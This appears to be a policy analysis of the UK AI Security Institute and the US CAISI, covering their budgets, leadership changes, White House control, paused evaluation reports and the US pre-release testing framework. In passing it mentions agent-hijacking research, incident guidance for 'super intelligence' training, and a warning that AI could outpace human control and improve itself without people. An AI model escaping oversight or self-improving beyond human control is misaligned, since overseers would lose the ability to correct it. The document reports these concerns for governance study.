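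Scale also wanted to know how much a novice gains from using a model. A score of 67% doesn't measure that, because the novice might have found the same facts in a textbook, or might be unable to carry out a correct procedure. The UK institute's virus study came closer to measuring it. The centre seems to be moving towards measuring such gains too. In late 2026 it issued draft guidance on how to do so and invited comments until February 2027.

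Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government chose chemistry as the subject. He said officials must analyse the results and make the policy decisions, but that Scale could build similar tests for any subject the government wanted. As a contractor with a testing business, Scale has a commercial interest in more tests, but that does not give it control over what the government does with the results.

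### Guidance on agents and testing

The centre also published advice on how to test AI and use it securely. Its work on agent hijacking had started before the renaming, and it later launched an initiative meant to ensure that people would adopt agents "with confidence" and that agents would work securely for their users. These aims need not conflict, since businesses have good reason to avoid agents that leak their passwords.

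CAISI took comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until the end of March 2026. The draft said that consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible were "only beginning to emerge". CAISI also published documents on the statistics of testing and on monitoring AI after release.

One of the newest items on NIST's list is guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of "super intelligence". With this guidance, the centre's public work again covers part of the problem of loss of control, which Lutnick had not named. The list includes no recent evaluation mainly about whether a model would escape oversight, though the UK institute has published repeatedly on that subject.

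### The halt in publication

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the president's new order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeated this explanation, which came from unnamed sources, and described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, said the instruction had intensified the debate in Washington over who should assess these models.

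Within weeks, on 30 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials to let publication resume, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that the reports helped America keep its competitive edge.

The centre released its GLM-5.2 report on 17 July, less than six weeks after the reported order. It published its assessments of Kimi K3 on 23 July and GLM-5.3 on 17 September. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", which is an overstatement given these releases. The Associated Press also dated Congress's questions to August, overlooking Budd's letter.

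In the narrower August letter, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick why the centre had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The committee's Democrats linked the gap to the lack of a permanent director. The information was already missing from the DeepSeek V4 report of 1 May, so the omission can't have begun with the June order. The realignment explanation also fits the omission poorly, because the White House had specifically asked for this research.

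| Information | Before the reported halt | From June to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities of Chinese models | Public | Public again from 17 July |
| Political content of Chinese models | Public in 2025, missing in May 2026 | Missing from both July reports |
| Scores of American models used for comparison | Public, with names | Public with names for GLM-5.2, without names in the text on Kimi K3 |
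| Reports devoted to an American model | Joint tests in 2024, none listed since the renaming | None listed |
| Terms for testing American models | Web text on three agreements removed in May | Framework and key documents withheld |

Publication had therefore partly resumed by December. The centre was issuing guidance under its new name, but NIST listed no model evaluation after that of GLM-5.3. That gap of less than three months may mean little, because five months passed between the evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4.

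If the administration had paused reports only until it had implemented the order, it could have explained the new rules once they were ready. Officials finalised a voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that they had not released it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that around the start of November the administration declined to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them. It did so despite a September agreement between the two sides.

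Keeping dangerous findings from attackers justifies some secrecy, but it does not justify withholding a testing programme's general rules or the fact that a company has agreed to take part.

The result favours American sellers, because customers can read much more about weaknesses in Chinese products than in American ones. However, the reported order came from administration officials, and OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more support, so this looks more like political control of the centre than control by the companies it tests. Outsiders can check that the centre still works on hacking, biology and chemistry, but for unreleased American models they have to rely on what the government says.

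## Money, leadership and place in government

Both institutes are units inside government departments, and no act of Parliament or Congress created them, so ministers and presidents could rename them without a vote. Ministers and presidents can also move the institutes, replace their directors and decide what they publish.

### Budgets

The US centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November 2026. The comparison seems to use the £60 million planned for the UK institute in 2026/27, or about $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If an experienced researcher costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would employ 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and, according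 to AISI, priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion.

The UK institute's budget did not at first grow after the renaming. In October 2025, eight months later, DSIT (2025) planned to cut it from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million in each of the next four years. The £60 million was meant to "maintain current operations". This was a 9% cut before inflation, while the ministry's total research budget was due to grow in real terms. If the government had renamed the institute to give it a large new role in defence, it would probably have increased the budget.

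Ministers changed course on 24 October 2026, when the chancellor, John Healey, gave the institute an additional £120 million for testing and for developing technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If he spreads the money over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year, about 13 times the US centre's current budget. The increase was probably due more to security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which had alarmed the public in the months before, than to the institute's new name.

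American legislators also want to spend more, but they haven't agreed how much. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte to put the centre into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to provide the money in separate spending laws. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

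The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would restore the initials CAISI. After the committee's vote, the full House and the Senate would still have to pass the bill. A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not by itself stop a president from directing the centre's work as long as the centre remained inside a government department.

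### Directors

| Body | Head | Time in post | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Oliver Ilott | Until September 2025 | Promoted to a senior AI post in DSIT |
| UK institute | Adam Beaumont (interim) | September 2025 to August 2026 | Returned to GCHQ |
| UK institute | Henry de Zoete | Since August 2026 | In post |
| US centre | Elizabeth Kelly | Until February 2025 | Left after Trump returned to office |
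| US centre | Collin Burns | A few days in April 2026 | Removed |
| US centre | Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Resigned |
| US centre | Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | Also runs NIST |

Burns's removal is the clearest case of politicians controlling who works at either body. A Commerce Department official told the Daily Signal that the department had decided to move in a different direction and thanked Burns, who was still completing the formalities of joining (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). The Hill reported that the White House had pushed him out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic (cited in PYMNTS, *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, 2026). The Washington Post reported that the White House acted after realising that he had once worked at Anthropic (cited in MeriTalk, *CAISI Director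 Chris Fall Stepping Down*).

Burns's removal looks more like a test of loyalty than a rule on conflicts of interest. The administration was in open conflict with Anthropic, which it had designated a supply-chain risk the month before. An employer might reasonably worry that a former Anthropic researcher would be lenient with Anthropic's models, but Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and none of these accounts gives that as a reason. The removal is also some evidence against the view that the AI industry as a whole controls the centre, although Anthropic's competitors may have welcomed it.

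Fall resigned after three months. The department gave no reason, but an official said the appointment had always been temporary. Raman became acting head three weeks after being sworn in as director of NIST. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that the department expected to announce a new director in the coming weeks, but the centre still had no permanent director in November. Someone who also runs NIST can give the centre little time, and an acting head may find it harder to refuse instructions.

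The centre lost staff as well as directors, though the Associated Press did not say how many. It also lost standing abroad. Goo (2025) reported in *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair* that Ilott was chosen in July 2025 to chair the international network of institutes, a post Kelly had left vacant.

British appointments raised a different worry because Beaumont, the institute's interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* expected him to strengthen the institute's links with the intelligence agencies. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* went further, interpreting the appointment as a step towards "security and defense and away from safety".

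The last part of that reading does not fit what the institute did under Beaumont, when it published its trends report and expanded its fund for alignment research. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). His successor, Henry de Zoete, came from outside the intelligence world. As Rishi Sunak's adviser, de Zoete had led the work on the Bletchley summit and on setting up the AI Safety Institute, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

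De Zoete had also been digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Brexit, and a key ally of leading figures in the last Conservative government (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). A Labour government had therefore chosen someone from its opponents' circle to lead the institute, which he had helped to found under its old name. That is good evidence for the continuity explanation but weaker evidence of independence, since he made his career as an adviser to ministers.

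### Reporting to the White House

White House officials were involved in running the US centre months before the press noticed. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that around April 2026, the month of Burns's removal, Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage the centre with him. It also reported a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to report to the two men. A White House official attributed the changes to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

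A month later, the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. Some critics fear that the administration will politicise judgements about cyber-attacks and biological weapons, or tone down findings to suit technology companies. Others think being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

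The hopeful view has some merit, because a body that other officials can overlook might well benefit from powerful allies. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities, it did not name the centre among the agencies involved, although hacking tests had become a large part of the centre's work. But by November the centre had gained neither a larger budget nor a permanent director from its closeness to the White House.

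The centre had little legal independence to lose. It had always answered to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss, although the Associated Press called it "an independent division" of the Commerce Department. The White House had also intervened in what the centre published before the new arrangement. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), a secondary account, names Cairncross among those who ordered the June halt. Senator Ted Budd sent his objection to the White House, and his office sent Lutnick only a copy.

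Reporting directly to the White House removes a layer of officials who might have questioned or delayed an instruction. Kratsios's role also creates a possible conflict of interest, because he is a former executive of Scale AI, which builds tests with the centre. That doesn't show that he has favoured the company, but staff who report to him may hesitate to end the partnership.

In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government, and announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios, Cairncross and Clayton can now all claim some authority over the centre, which has a budget of $10 million.

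Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh doubt that any ordinary federal agency can still provide neutral oversight. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), they argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' independence. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to AI developers, so developers could no longer pick their own. Fees from companies that opted in would finance the system. This would address one route to industry capture, but Congress would also have to protect the clearinghouse from the president.

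### Is the American framework a licensing system?

The centre has a role in the framework under which developers give the US government access to models before release. The administration opposed such oversight until spring 2026. Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) attributed the reversal largely to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

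Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had suggested approving AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The technology industry and other White House officials objected, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The order Trump signed on 2 June was much milder. Developers could volunteer to have their models benchmarked and to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order also ruled out any mandatory licence.

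CSIS took these terms at face value and regarded the order as timid. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* instead called it a "de facto mandatory" licensing requirement that no leading developer could refuse. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* took the same view after officials finalised the framework in August. The disagreement is about what would happen to a company that declined to take part.

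OpenAI's experience suggests that refusing would be difficult. On 26 June the company confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. It said this should not become "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk intelligence firm RANE. Officials did not finalise the framework until more than a month later, so this is evidence of how the administration treats developers rather than of what the framework requires. But developers that remember it will probably not see the next request as optional.

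Secrecy strengthens the government's position. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* first asks which models the framework covers. It accepts that officials may need to classify their red-teaming benchmarks, but argues that they could still publish a threshold of computing power or capability so that developers would know whether they faced a review. Without a published threshold, a company has to ask officials whether the framework applies to its model, and officials can treat rival companies differently unnoticed.

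This does not look like a system that the developers designed for themselves. They seem to have helped weaken the order, but they then had to accept restrictions that at least one of them publicly disliked. The centre does not necessarily hold the power either, since it may do much of the measuring while national security agencies and the White House decide how to act on the results. That could explain why OpenAI asked for more money and support for the centre, as a company might prefer an examiner that works in the open to an intelligence agency.

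### Moving to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham's government announced on 21 July 2026 that it would abolish DSIT, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported. In a fact sheet published the next day, the government said that the Cabinet Office would lead on AI adoption across the civil service, and that AI strategy, public sector adoption and the UK institute would move there "to deliver this step change". The government's wish to use more AI was the only reason it gave for moving the institute, which tests AI for dangers.

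This is better evidence for the co-option explanation than the new name is. A department that has promised to put AI into every part of the civil service has an interest in reassuring test results. But this conflict of interest existed before the move, because DSIT had also housed both the institute and teams that promoted AI. The institute is now closer to the prime minister, which could make it easier for its staff to warn him, but also easier to put pressure on them.

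Commentators disagreed about whether the move would help. Grace Carter, who handles government affairs at the software company Elastic, thought it would give the institute more direct influence across government, according to SC Magazine UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*. She was less sure that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre would keep working closely once AI and cyber policy belonged to different departments. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the abolition of DSIT a mistake and pointed out that the AI minister now had to divide his time between two departments. In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko said that such reorganisations take 12 months, "an eternity in AI", and asked for assurances that the institute would keep its momentum,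 Computer Weekly reported.

The House of Commons business committee asked in July to meet the institute and waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date when MPs would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The delay may only reflect the upheaval of a new department and a new director. But no statute sets out the institute's duties to Parliament, so MPs depend largely on such letters.

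The institute's letter to Burnham is the best test so far of whether it can speak freely from its new position. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to him on 29 November, and his office published the four-page letter the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), besides its warning about control, the institute wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. It also thought that AI systems had come much closer in recent months to improving themselves without human involvement.

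A government interested only in adoption would not want to hear that. But it suited Burnham, because he wanted the G20 countries to agree on AI in 2027 and used the letter to explain why. A harder test would be a finding that embarrassed him, such as one that a model his departments already relied on was unsafe. His own office published the letter, so the case does not show that the institute could have published it against his wishes.

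### What the companies provide

The British institute has no power like the one the White House used on OpenAI. A minister told Parliament that developers respect the institute and "that is why it has early access". Access that depends on respect is insecure, because a company can withdraw it after a critical report. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds also criticised the voluntary approach, saying that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The institute could not have blocked Grok's release whatever it found, so her example shows the limits of its powers more than a failure of its science.

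The institute also draws many of its leaders from the companies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Few people outside the companies know how to test the largest models, so a ban on hiring from the companies would leave the institute less able to contradict them. But former colleagues may share assumptions about what counts as acceptable. In August 2025 Leung also became the prime minister's AI adviser. This gave the institute a direct way to get its findings to Downing Street, but it also involved her in policies that those findings might cast doubt on.

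Developers' money has so far gone mostly to projects other than the institute's testing. OpenAI paid for about a fifth of the Alignment Project. In October 2026 the government announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits cost a developer much less than their face value, and a lab that builds its methods around two companies' models may find it hard to stop using them. If the institute accepted credits on that scale for its evaluations, its independence would be much more doubtful. This is less likely because the institute has access to public computing, but it still needs the companies' permission to test models before release.

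### Defence and intelligence

There is much less evidence of military use than of political control. In a written answer in March 2026, Narayan said that the government's national security agenda would support the development of "AI-enabled defence and security capabilities", and that the institute's work complemented this. His wording links the institute more closely to military AI than Kyle's did in 2025. But "complemented" could mean that the institute studies the dangers while others build the systems.

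The institute's planned budget came from DSIT's research funds, and the £120 million came from the chancellor. Healey has long argued for higher defence spending, but he announced the increase alongside measures against cyber-attacks and biological threats, not as part of a programme for the armed forces. The institute has more visible links with Britain's intelligence services, through Beaumont and the national security figures on its advisory board, than with the army.

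Intelligence and cyber officials have gained influence over the US centre's work, but this doesn't mean that the Pentagon uses the centre's results to approve weapons. Outsiders would struggle to tell if it did, because the framework's benchmarks are classified. In Britain, it is publicly known that the Ministry of Defence has set up its own platform for screening models.
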